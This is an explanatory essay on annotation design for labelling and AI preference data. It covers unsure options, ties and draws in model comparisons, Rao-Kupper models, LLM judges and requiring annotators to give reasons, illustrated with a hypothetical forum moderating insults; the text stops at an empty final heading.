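On average, right votes lead wrong ones by 2μ − 1. At 60% accuracy, six people in ten vote correctly and four do not, so the lead is 0.2. Chance can easily overturn a small lead, and halving the lead quadruples the number of votes needed. With the unsure option, everyone who votes has an accuracy of at least *T*, so the lead is at least 2*T* − 1. But only a share η of people vote, so the forum has to ask an average of 1/η people to get each vote.

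In each of two hypothetical crowds, a quarter of the people are 90% accurate, and *T* is 0.9. The rest guess in one crowd and are 70% accurate in the other. The last two columns below give the number of people a majority vote needs to be right 95% of the time, calculated directly from the accuracies rather than with the formulas.

| Accuracy of the rest | μ | Term without option | Term with option | People without option | People with option |
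|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.60 | 25 | 6.25 | about 67 | about 12 |
| 70% | 0.75 | 4 | 6.25 | 9 | about 12 |

If the rest guess, their votes add only noise, and the "unsure" option saves a lot. If the rest are 70% accurate, discarding their votes loses more than it gains. Getting them to decline would also be expensive, because the forum would have to pay more than 0.7 cents for an "unsure" answer, which is more than it would pay on average for one of their labels.

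The terms 25, 6.25 and 4 are the leading terms of upper bounds on the number of people needed, with constants left out. An upper bound is a number that is certainly enough, but fewer may be enough too. The terms can therefore show which design is likely to be cheaper, but not how much it will cost.

The calculation also assumes honest people who judge their own accuracy well. Ding and Zhou first derive the term with *T* and η for an ideal filter that admits people by their true accuracy, but a real unsure option relies on their confidence. If the guessers in the first crowd are confident, the option filters nobody out. Ding and Zhou add corrections for misjudged confidence and suggest testing everyone on one or a few items with known answers before the work begins. They tried this only on simulated workers, whose mean accuracy was 52%. The option reduced the number of people needed, most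 when workers' abilities varied widely.

A requester who doesn't know the crowd's abilities can still look for a good threshold *T*. A higher *T* makes each vote more reliable but leaves fewer votes. Ding and Zhou's algorithm tries several thresholds as the work proceeds and increasingly uses the one with the highest product of (2*T* − 1)² and the share of people who answer.

Their model treats all items as equally hard, so an unsure answer can only mean that the annotator is weak. On the forum, an unsure answer often means that the comment is difficult or the rule is unclear. Unsure answers given for those reasons have value, which the model's cost terms leave out.

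### Weighing mistakes against the cost of "unsure"

A single payment for "unsure" is the same whichever mistake the annotator avoids, but the forum may consider a wrong accusation worse than a missed insult. In a forced choice, an annotator who thinks a wrong accusation is three times as bad should say "violation" only when its probability *p* is above 0.75. An unsure option adds a third choice with a fixed loss *d*, which the annotator can compare with the expected loss from a wrong accusation, (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and from a missed violation, *p* × C_FN.

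Saying "violation" has a lower expected loss than "unsure" when *p* > 1 − *d*/C_FP, and saying "no violation" does when *p* < *d*/C_FN. Between those values, the annotator should click "unsure". With C_FP = 3, C_FN = 1 and *d* = 0.5, this range runs from 0.50 to 0.83. Annotators who are 60% or 80% sure of a violation should therefore both click "unsure", although the one who is 80% sure would have said "violation" in a forced choice. If *d* rises to 0.75, the two limits meet and nobody should use the option.

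The size of *d* depends on what happens to the comment next. If it goes to a moderator, *d* should include the moderator's time and the chance that the moderator is wrong too. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) defines the cost of passing an item to an expert similarly, as a fixed fee plus a penalty if the expert errs. With a fee of 0.3, a penalty of 2 and a 10% chance of error, *d* would be 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

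The forum can build these costs into its payments for known-answer comments. It could pay 3 cents for a correct label, nothing for a wrong "violation", 2 cents for a wrong "no violation" and 2.5 cents for "unsure". "Violation" then earns 3*p* cents on average, which is more than 2.5 only when *p* is above 0.83. "No violation" earns 3 − *p* cents on average, which is more than 2.5 only when *p* is below 0.50, so both limits are the same as before.

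The calculation implies that annotators should click "unsure" more often when a context statement makes mistakes seem worse but "unsure" no worse. Suppose a statement that stresses the consequences makes both mistakes seem twice as bad. C_FP becomes 6 and C_FN becomes 2, and the unsure range widens to between 0.25 and 0.92. The threshold in a forced choice stays at 0.75 because it depends only on the ratio of C_FP to C_FN. If only a wrong accusation seems worse, the unsure range still widens, because its upper limit rises while the lower one stays at 0.50.

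The label experiments described above do not test this. Balagopalan and colleagues gave annotators no unsure option. Beck and colleagues offered one but did not vary the stated consequences. Shah and Zhou varied what annotators themselves could lose, not what could happen to anyone else. The forum could test this by giving two random groups the same question and unsure option, and telling only one group that a violation leads to a suspension.

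### What happens when unsure answers are dropped

The forum has to decide how to count unsure answers, however it pays for them. The easiest method is to drop them and take the majority of the rest. Suppose ten annotators judge whether "Nice work, genius" mocks a member. Three say yes, one says no and six are unsure. Without the six, three out of four say yes, which looks like fairly clear agreement.

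Suppose the forum then asks the six for their best guess, and five of them lean towards no because they suspect friendly teasing. The full count is now four yes and six no. Dropping the unsure answers had reversed the majority because the people who saw teasing were more often unsure than those who saw mockery.

Dropping unsure answers does little harm if unsure people lean the same way as everyone else, as they roughly did when the 1974 survey asked Americans about the courts. But the forum can't tell whether its unsure annotators lean the same way as the rest unless it asks at least some of them to guess.

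Annotators also give more unsure answers on harder items. Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, used 2,999 consumer complaints that ten annotators had sorted into six categories, such as "mortgage" and "student loan". The instructions, reproduced in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026), let annotators abstain if they were not sure. They abstained on about 3% of the easiest complaints and 17% of the hardest. An agreement score based only on the labels they gave would make the task look easier than it was.

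Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan argue that an abstention can itself be informative. If annotators mostly decline to label complaints that fall between two categories, a missing label suggests that the complaint lies near the border. But it gives no information about the categories if annotators decline for an unrelated reason, such as the length of the complaint.

They built this into a method for choosing which items to send to annotators and tried it on the complaints. At the two largest labelling budgets, it led to fewer errors than a method that accounted only for the chance of getting no answer. At the smallest budget, choosing the items with the most uncertain model predictions worked better. The test kept the annotators' real abstentions but replaced their labels with correct ones, so it doesn't show how the method handles their mistakes.

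### Experts, more annotators and soft labels

An expert can supply missing knowledge or settle an unclear rule, but can't tell what the commenter meant by "Classic Dave". An expert's label for that comment would replace several people's doubts with one person's view, and the forum should not record it as more certain than an opinion.

Adding annotators works if enough of them have the missing knowledge. If half the annotators know the word "numpty", the forum has to ask two people on average for each usable label. If nine in ten are unsure, three labels take 30 people on average, and the three who answer may simply be the most confident. Asking people until three have given a label has the same bias as dropping the unsure answers, and it costs more.

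A soft label can preserve the doubt. For the three yes, one no and six unsure answers about "Nice work, genius", the forum could count each "unsure" as half a yes and half a no, which gives 60% yes. But the best guesses would have given 40% yes, so an even split can mislead too. The forum could instead record 30% yes, 10% no and 60% unsure. This second method assumes nothing about how the unsure people lean, but the software has to learn "unsure" as a third answer. It suits a forum whose moderators will read the comments that the software labels "unsure".

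Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit, and compared two ways of including the unsure answers in soft labels. They gave each "yes" a weight of 1 in both methods, and each "unsure" a weight of 1 in one method and 0.5 in the other. They rescaled each annotator's weights to add up to 1, then averaged over the annotators, about six per image.

Suppose three people look at a scrawl that could be a 4 or a 9, and all rule out the other eight digits.

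| Annotator | Marks for 4 and 9 | Share for 4 if "unsure" counts 1 | Share for 4 if "unsure" counts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, unsure | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| B | yes, no | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | unsure, unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.67 | 0.72 |

The weight made no consistent difference to the accuracy of models trained on these labels. Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small models on each of two image collections, and tested them separately on images that annotators agreed on and images they disagreed on. Measured against the new human labels, accuracy was higher with the weight of 0.5 in nine of the twelve comparisons, but always by less than two percentage points. Accuracy often varied by more than that between training runs on the same labels.

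Rescaling may be one reason, because it can discard an annotator's doubt. Someone who marks 4 as "unsure" and every other digit as "no" adds a full vote for 4 under either weight.

Using soft labels at all made a larger difference. For images that divided annotators in the deliberately ambiguous collection, models trained on soft labels with the 0.5 weight were 4.4 to 6.3 points more accurate than models trained on the majority label alone. Their predicted probabilities were also much closer to the spread of human answers. But the improvement can't be attributed to the unsure option, because soft labels also preserve disagreement between confident annotators, and the study didn't train any model on labels with the unsure answers removed.

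Pavlovic and colleagues warn that results for digits and small models may not apply to language. They also note that their method ignores differences in how much doubt people need before they click "unsure". The forum would have both problems. It should at least store every annotator's raw answer, because it can compute any of these labels from the raw answers later but can't recover the answers from a majority label.

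### Sending items to people when a model is unsure

A language model can also output a confidence level for a label, and projects increasingly use this to decide which items people should see. The model labels every item, and software sends the low-confidence ones to people. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls this the dominant way of combining language models with human annotators.

The confidence score may come from the probabilities the model computes when choosing its words, or the model may output the score as a number in its answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a prompt for the second method, which includes a political advertisement and the label the model gave it, and requests the probability, from 0 to 1, that the label is right.

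Someone then has to set the level of doubt at which people take over. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds to send items with little uncertainty to a fast, cheap model, those in the middle to a slower reasoning model, and the rest to a human. To set the thresholds, the researchers collect human labels for a random part of a sample and calculate a cautious upper limit on the error rate for each pair of thresholds. They then pick the cheapest pair whose limit is below the error rate they will accept.

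On a set of mathematics problems, this cost 78.5% less than using only human experts and kept errors below 5%. Scores based on the models' internal probabilities were more reliable than their stated confidence. The method treats the human label as correct, which is reasonable in mathematics. On the forum, an "error" might only mean that the model disagreed with whoever happened to label the comment.

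Language models have been getting better at stating their confidence, but unevenly. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked 19 language models to label texts in 18 tasks and state their confidence from 0 to 100. They compared these models with Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a probability for every label instead of writing text. Jev's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than that of 16 of the 19 models. The other three, all recent Claude models, did better than Jev. The best of them had a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 7 percentage points, compared with about 16 for Jev.

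Routing saved money even with Jev's less accurate confidence scores. When Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's high-confidence labels and sent the other items to a language model, the results were at least as good as with the language model alone, at a quarter to half of the cost. But on a typical task, Jev was right on only 81.5% of the items for which it reported at least 90% confidence. For empathy in peer-support conversations, it was right on 38.3% of such items, compared with a base rate of 37.1%. A requester who relied on those confidence scores would have accepted mostly wrong labels.

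Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found that routing by a language model's stated uncertainty reduced the need for experts to label satellite images. *Double Triangle Annotation* uses agreement between independent models instead of stated confidence. That removes the problem of a single overconfident model, although models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

People who receive the uncertain items should label them without seeing the model's answer. Research cited in *Double Triangle Annotation* found that annotators who see a model's label tend to defer to it. Beck found that people corrected fewer suggested answers when they had to type in the right value to report an error. A follow-up screen may similarly discourage them from clicking "unsure".

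A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether people agree. Ibrahim and Zaki compared confidence with a single agreed label for each item, so a model could do well on that test and still have high confidence on comments that divide the forum's members. To check for this, the forum could ask several members to label a random sample of the comments with the highest model confidence, giving them an unsure option and hiding the model's labels.

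## Ties and forced choices when people rate AI answers

So far, the forum's annotators have judged one comment at a time. Developers of AI assistants more often show annotators a request with two answers and ask which is better. These judgments are used for RLHF or a public ranking of models. A comparison can end without a winner for several reasons. Many projects either give annotators a single button for all these cases or make them pick a winner anyway.

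### Equal, incomparable or unknown

Suppose the forum uses a language model to draft messages to members who break its rule, and annotators compare two drafts to the member who posted "Nice work, genius".

- *Equally good.* The drafts make the same points in slightly different words.
- *Cannot compare.* One draft is warm but vague about the rule. The other is cold but quotes it exactly. The annotator can't rank them, yet would not call them equal.
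- *I don't know.* One draft gives the member 14 days to appeal and the other gives 30. Only one is right, and the annotator doesn't know which.

If the two drafts were equal, correcting a small typo in one would make it better than the other. If they were incomparable, the correction wouldn't settle the choice between warmth and precision. In the third case, the annotator only needs to look up the appeal period.

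The three responses also have different uses in training. "Equally good" means that the drafts should get the same score. "I don't know" gives no information about the scores, and "cannot compare" suggests that a single score is the wrong way to describe the drafts. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) raises the objection that people may be unable to tell incomparable options from equal or uncertain ones. This concern seems fair for an annotator who has already compared many pairs that day.

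### How developers record them

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, treated "tie" and "can't tell" as separate answers. To train simulated robots and game-playing agents, they showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. The contractors pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, up for "tie" and down for "can't tell". For a robot balancing a pendulum, the researchers told contractors to expect many ties where the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" where it was off the screen.

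The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, which trained the system to score them equally, and they discarded the "can't tell" pairs. The "can't tell" option covered both clips that contractors did not understand and clips that they found hard to evaluate, so the label did not distinguish between the two.

In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and rated the difference on a four-point scale, whose lowest point was "negligibly better / unsure". Annotators would therefore give the same rating whether they found the answers nearly identical or could follow neither. Meta labelled one answer in every pair the winner and the other the loser. The training objective pushed the winner's score above the loser's, but by a smaller margin when the answers were rated as similar.

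Meta's helpfulness reward model, trained on these choices, scored the annotators' preferred answer higher in 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs on the helpfulness test. For "negligibly better / unsure" pairs, it did so in 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Either many annotators chose almost at random, or the model failed to detect differences that they noticed.

According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), human preference data rarely includes an option for indifference. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had to choose a winner unless they skipped the task or marked "Neither response is valid", which meant that both answers were too bad to compare. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), removes any pair that at least one annotator marked this way and, for each remaining pair, keeps the three annotations that agree most.

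Other projects allow ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Language models that act as judges may also have this option. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces a prompt based on the Arena-Hard benchmark that lists "Tie, relatively the same" among five verdicts. Neither scale has a separate response for "cannot compare" or "I don't know".

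Even when annotators can report a small difference between two answers, developers often discard the pair. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Meta filtered out pairs with similar answers before training Llama 3's reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where people rated one answer "much better", because their weaker preferences were unstable. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they preferred the same answer as before in 68% of them.

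### A model with room for ties

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents as the standard approach. Each answer has a strength λ, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

The reward model's score *r* is the logarithm of an answer's strength, so the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins 75% of the time and B wins the other 25%. Two equally strong answers each win half the time, because the model doesn't allow ties.

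Rao and Kupper extended the model in 1967. They reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences and will call a tie when the difference they perceive falls below some threshold. Their model adds a number ν, which is at least 1 and grows with that threshold:

- P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + νλ_B)
- P(B wins) = λ_B / (λ_B + νλ_A)
- P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λ_Aλ_B / [(λ_A + νλ_B)(λ_B + νλ_A)]

When ν = 1, the probability of a tie is zero and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. When ν = 3, two equally strong answers tie half the time. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A wins with probability 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.5, B wins with probability 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and they tie with probability 0.4.

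### What a forced winner costs

Suppose 100 of the forum's annotators compare drafts A and B, and 50 prefer A, 10 prefer B and 40 see no difference. The forum could treat the 40 ties in four ways.

| Treatment of the 40 ties | Votes for A and B | Estimated strength of A relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators must choose, and toss a coin | 70 and 30 on average | 2.3 |
| Half a vote to each draft | 70 and 30 | 2.3 |
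| Drop them | 50 and 10 | 5 |
| Fit the Rao-Kupper model | 50 and 10, with 40 ties | 3 |

Forcing a choice makes A look weaker than it is, and dropping the ties makes it look stronger. The Rao-Kupper estimate is exactly right only because the example assumes annotators behave as that model describes. Half-votes and coin tosses give A the same total on average, but the tosses add noise that will often move it anywhere between 64 and 76.

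The noise matters more with few annotators. If three people see no difference between two drafts and each picks one at random, one draft always gets a majority, and a quarter of the time the records wrongly show a unanimous preference (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25).

A forced choice also hides the difference between indifference and conflict. If 100 annotators all find the drafts equal, they will split about 50 to 50, but they will also do so if half strongly prefer the warm draft and half the precise one. In the first case the forum can send either draft, while in the second either draft will annoy many members. Conflict is common. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that in MultiPref, a dataset that allows ties, annotators disagreed about the winner in about 39% of pairs, not counting those where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, 22% of pairs had an overall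 preference of zero in cases where annotators disagreed. Those annotators could not report a tie, so a zero does not establish that they found the responses equal.

An annotator who sees no difference between two answers may always click the one on the left, or the longer one, instead of choosing at random. A model trained on enough choices of the longer answer would learn to write longer answers.

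### Training on tied pairs

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested what happens when near-ties are treated as ordinary wins in training. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as the winner. They also tried the method on summaries of online posts.

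Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the models worse on all three test sets, probably because DPO trains the model to widen the gap between winner and loser in every pair, even when the two hardly differ. Chen and colleagues then replaced the Bradley-Terry formula inside DPO with the Rao-Kupper one and labelled the tied pairs as ties, so that training pushed their scores together. This prevented the loss of performance, as did a second formula for ties, by Davidson.

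The tied pairs also kept the trained model closer to the original, which can prevent training from distorting its behaviour. But the main finding is that ties do no harm when the method accounts for them, not that they help. The researchers identified ties from automatic scores, so no person declared a tie in these experiments either. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a reward model that allows for ties, and likewise calls for datasets in which people have labelled them.

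A developer who uses ordinary DPO therefore has good reason to leave near-ties out of training, but should still let annotators mark them and keep their raw ratings for methods that can use them.

### What a draw between two models means

On public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and pick a winner or declare a draw. Rating systems borrowed from chess then update the models' scores. A draw usually moves the two ratings closer together, on the assumption that the models are about equally good.

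Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned the assumption that draws show equality. They replayed about 160,000 comparisons from three datasets in order, predicting each result from the ratings so far. Between 30% and 40% of the comparisons were draws. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after draws, the predictions improved by 0.5% to 3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Leaving out the same number of comparisons at random did not help. The gains are small (for Elo on one dataset, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%), but if draws showed equality, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

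GPT-4.1 rated the questions in 3,000 comparisons for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. For example, a strong and a weak model will both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. Draws were almost equally common however far apart the models' ratings were, though slightly rarer between the most unequal models.

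*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) suggests the opposite. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, draws were more common when the votes were more evenly divided (a correlation of −0.575 between the draw rate and the winning margin). The median draw rate for the closest pairs was 21.1%, which is lower than the overall rate in Tang and colleagues' data, so the two analyses must differ in their data or their definition of a draw.

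Both findings can be true. In a single comparison, whether the answers look alike may depend mostly on the question. Over hundreds of comparisons, the differences between easy and hard questions average out, and a weak effect of the models' similarity shows up. If so, a single draw is poor evidence that two models are equal, but a high draw rate over many varied questions is better evidence.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* shows that dropping draws altogether makes small differences between models look easier to detect than they are, much as dropping the 40 ties inflated the strength of draft A. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) instead fits versions of the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, which give draws their own probability, to the Chatbot Arena votes. The forum could also record what each question asked, to help it tell whether a draw reflects an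 easy question or a close contest.

### When more than one rating is defensible

Annotators face a similar problem when they rate a single answer. Suppose they have to rate whether one of the forum's drafts is rude, and it begins, "As you surely know, we have a rule about insults." An annotator may be quite certain that "rude" and "not rude" are both reasonable ratings, because the instructions don't define rudeness. A forced choice records only one of them, as it does for a comment that fits two labels.

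*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) studies how items with more than one reasonable rating affect the choice of a language model to replace human raters. Developers usually have people and candidate models each pick one rating per item, then select the model that agrees best with the people. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking both for a response set, meaning every rating that could reasonably apply.

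The two methods can disagree. Suppose ten people rate the draft, and the forum runs each of two candidate judges on it ten times.

| | Only "rude" is reasonable | Only "not rude" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Says "rude" when forced | Includes "rude" in response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Judge X | 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Judge Y | 3 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The four people who accept both ratings choose "not rude" when they must pick one. Judge X accepts the same ratings as they do but chooses "rude" when forced. On forced choices, judge Y matches the people perfectly and judge X scores poorly. But if the forum wants to hold back any draft that most people could reasonably call rude, judge X's rating leads to the right decision, while judge Y's rating lets the draft be sent.

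More annotators would not solve this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the task tells raters what to do when several ratings fit. In the example, three votes for "rude" and seven for "not rude" could come from people with no doubts or from a group in which nearly everyone accepts both answers. Adding a "maybe" option would fix a yes-or-no task, provided the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

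In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that a judge selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than one selected with response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets on a task about toxic comments but ranked seventh by forced choice. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which ranked first by forced choice, was 30% less consistent with human decisions.

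The 31% figure is the largest gap, and on some tasks both methods selected the same judge. The figure also depends on an assumption about how often people would accept both ratings. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers constructed the human response sets, trying a range of probabilities that someone who chose the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They took this range from language models, which they could ask for both a forced choice and all acceptable ratings. On one task, about the fluency of summaries, the probability ran from 0.10 to 0.53 depending on the model. How often people accept both ratings remains to be measured.

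In the simulations, collecting both forced-choice and response-set ratings for only 100 items worked almost as well as collecting response sets for every item. When only forced choices were available, the best method was to compare the full distributions of human and model ratings rather than the majority labels.

Response sets take more thought than single ratings because annotators must consider every option. A tired annotator could also tick everything, which would be as easy as clicking "unsure". Response sets are not always the right target, either. If the forum wants to predict whether its moderators would send a draft, a forced choice measures that directly, because the moderators must either send it or not.

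### When to force a choice

The best argument for forcing a choice is that people often have a weak preference that a tie would hide. Suppose the 40 annotators who saw no difference between the two drafts would in fact pick the better one 60% of the time. If they had to choose, the better draft would lead by 8 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. A lead that small is weak evidence about one pair, but these preferences add up over thousands of pairs.

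*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found a much stronger signal behind apparent ties, though in a language model rather than in people. When the model scored answers separately, many pairs received identical scores. On 3,662 such pairs where one answer was in fact better, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time when it compared the two directly, and 78.5% of those picks were correct. This supports comparing answers directly over scoring them separately. It gives weaker support for removing the tie option, because the model could still choose a tie but rarely did.

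The other argument is that a tie button lets raters avoid the effort of choosing. Survey researchers make a similar argument against "don't know" options, and the evidence there is just as divided. To reduce this risk, Christiano and colleagues asked contractors on the game tasks to avoid "can't tell" unless they were truly confused. None of these studies randomly assigned people to compare AI answers with or without a tie button, so they can't show how many ties come from low effort.

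Forcing a choice makes most sense when the goal is to rank the answers, each comparison gets many votes, and the ranking method can handle noisy votes. A tie option is better when only a few people see each pair, when many answers are nearly identical, or when the goal is to learn whether users would notice a difference. For judging a single answer against a loose standard, response sets or a well-defined "maybe" are safer, especially if the ratings will be used to choose which model replaces the annotators.

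*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and calls the current way of aligning AI systems "flawed from the start", because it generally doesn't let people state that two options are incomparable. This criticism of the data is fair, but adding an "incomparable" option would not be enough, because a reward model that gives each answer one score must still rank the warm draft against the precise one, and the forum must still send one of them. Asking raters separately which draft is kinder and which is more exact would at least record the conflict, and the moderators could then decide openly how much each quality should count.

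For an ordinary comparison, the forum could combine the two designs. Annotators would choose the better draft and mark the difference as "clear", "slight" or "none that I can see", with a separate button for "I can't judge this". The forum would keep any weak preferences and could still treat choices marked "none that I can see" as ties. The separate button would fix the flaw in Meta's scale, where someone who doesn't know the appeal period gives the same response as someone who finds both drafts equally good.

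## Asking annotators for comments and reasons

Buttons can only record problems that the task's designer anticipated. If the forum's members start using "gardener" as a private insult, no button will cover it, but an annotator who knows about it can explain it if the task lets annotators answer in their own words. The forum can ask for such open feedback in four ways.

| Kind of feedback | What it can reveal | What it costs | How it might change labels |
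|---|---|---|---|
| Optional comment box on each item | Problems nobody foresaw | Someone's time to read the comments | Probably little, since annotators can ignore it |
| Required reason for each label | What the annotator treated as evidence | Extra time per item, especially at first | More care, but also a pull towards labels that are easy to justify |
| Questions to the task's author | Gaps in the instructions | The author's time while the work goes on | Later labels follow the answer and earlier ones don't |
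| Discussion among annotators | Why people disagree, and details some of them missed | Several people's time at once | Corrects mistakes or spreads them |

### Comment boxes

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, hired workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In trial rounds they included a comment box and offered the chance of a bonus for constructive suggestions. Workers wrote that the detailed instructions took too long to read and left them unsure where a page belonged. Each new round turned up more special cases, so the researchers eventually replaced the long definitions with four plain labels, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". (Röttger and colleagues' detailed guidelines did raise agreement, so this is no general argument for short instructions.)

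Comments can also expose missing information. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes a worker who lowered the rating of a page about dog adoption because the site was Australian and the searcher, "Alice", probably wanted an American one. The description of the search named no country. Without the comment, the lower rating would have looked like a difference of opinion about the page.

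Making comments compulsory seems to backfire. Kutlu and colleagues discuss an earlier guide, which found that many workers typed unhelpful text when comments were required, and that this text was hard to filter out. But an optional box can miss annotators who confidently misread the rule, because they see no problem to report.

### Requiring a reason for each label

In their main experiment, McDonnell and colleagues tested a narrower request, which was to copy two or three sentences from a web page supporting their label. Workers judged 700 pages in two versions of the task, one with this requirement and one where they gave only a label. Each version collected five judgments per page and paid 5 cents per page. The researchers compared the answers with labels from trusted assessors.

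| | Label only | Label and passage |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The researchers ignored the passages when calculating these figures, so any benefit came from asking annotators for them. They suggest that finding a plausible passage for a random answer takes about as much work as answering honestly.

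Experienced workers, those who completed at least 20 tasks, averaged 29 seconds when they had to supply a passage and 27 when they didn't. They made up 8% of the workers and gave about half of the judgments. People new to the task took longer, and their times fell more slowly when they had to supply a passage. In an older study that McDonnell and colleagues cite, trusted annotators took about twice as long when they had to mark the telling phrases in film reviews.

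Kutlu and colleagues extended the analysis, mostly using the same data. In the 43% of the data that survived a later loss, accuracy was higher with passages among both experienced workers (78.5% against 63%) and the rest (74.7% against 61.5%), so experienced workers do not explain the gain. Pay is harder to rule out. Since both versions paid the same, workers who expected the passage to slow them down may have avoided that version or given up on it. If careless people were most likely to leave, accuracy would have risen without anyone thinking harder. That effect would still help a forum that hires from an open crowd, but not one with a fixed team of annotators.

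A quoted passage also supports some labels better than others. One paragraph can prove that a page is relevant, but not that the rest of the page is irrelevant, and some workers typed "N/A". Likewise, an annotator can quote "genius" to support "insult", but has nothing to quote for "neither". If the forum required reasons only for "insult", "neither" would be the quicker answer, and tired annotators would find fewer insults. Kutlu and colleagues required a passage for every label because of this risk.

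When a second worker saw the first one's label and passage, they corrected 82% of the first one's errors and introduced none. McDonnell and colleagues also tried discarding judgments whose passages didn't resemble any other worker's, which raised the accuracy of five workers from 92% to 96%. But the same filter lowered accuracy in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with about 25,000 judgments, so an unusual reason is weak grounds for discarding a label.

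### Argument between annotators

Annotators can also be shown each other's reasons. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place, according to official guidelines with some surprising rules. On ten hard sentences, 51 workers who only gave an answer were right 59% of the time. Another 116 gave an answer, wrote a reason, read an argument for the opposite answer and could then change their answer. They were right 66% of the time at first and 71% at the end.

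The seven-point gain in first answers may have come from having to explain them. But these workers had also read arguments about earlier sentences, which could have taught them the guidelines. Drapeau and colleagues add that different kinds of workers may have stayed for the longer task.

Bad arguments also persuaded workers. In an early version, almost as many workers abandoned a correct answer as a wrong one. In a later test, workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading the researchers' better-written arguments and 20% of the time after reading other workers' arguments, but about the same share of changes were corrections in both cases.

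Labelling twenty sentences took 25 minutes with arguments and 15 without. Even so, when Drapeau and colleagues used only workers who wrote complex reasons, they got 84% accuracy with arguments, against 64% without, for the same money. (Kutlu and colleagues report this comparison the wrong way round.) Drapeau and colleagues had picked hard sentences, on which earlier workers' labels were furthest from the correct ones, and collecting more labels without arguments never raised accuracy above 65% on these. Arguments would probably help less on ordinary items.

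Live discussion seems to help more. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) had workers argue in real time, which raised accuracy on the same kind of task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems. In a word-guessing game, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. Both tasks have correct answers that discussion can uncover, but there may be no correct label for "You clearly haven't thought about this".

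Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, compared the "lived in" task with a more subjective one, spotting sarcasm in product reviews. They put workers into groups of three with one dissenter, had them discuss each disputed text in a chat, then asked each person privately for a final label or "irresolvable". Groups were less likely to agree when members blamed their disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste.

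They were also less likely to agree when everyone had contributed equally. Easy cases may have needed only one person's explanation, or talkative members may have kept arguing until the others gave in. The researchers had also promised 50 cents for each case on which the whole group gave the correct answer, which gave people a reason to agree. Scheduling was another drawback, since the work ran in four stages that began an hour apart, and 22% of the workers did not finish.

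### Why more agreement can mislead

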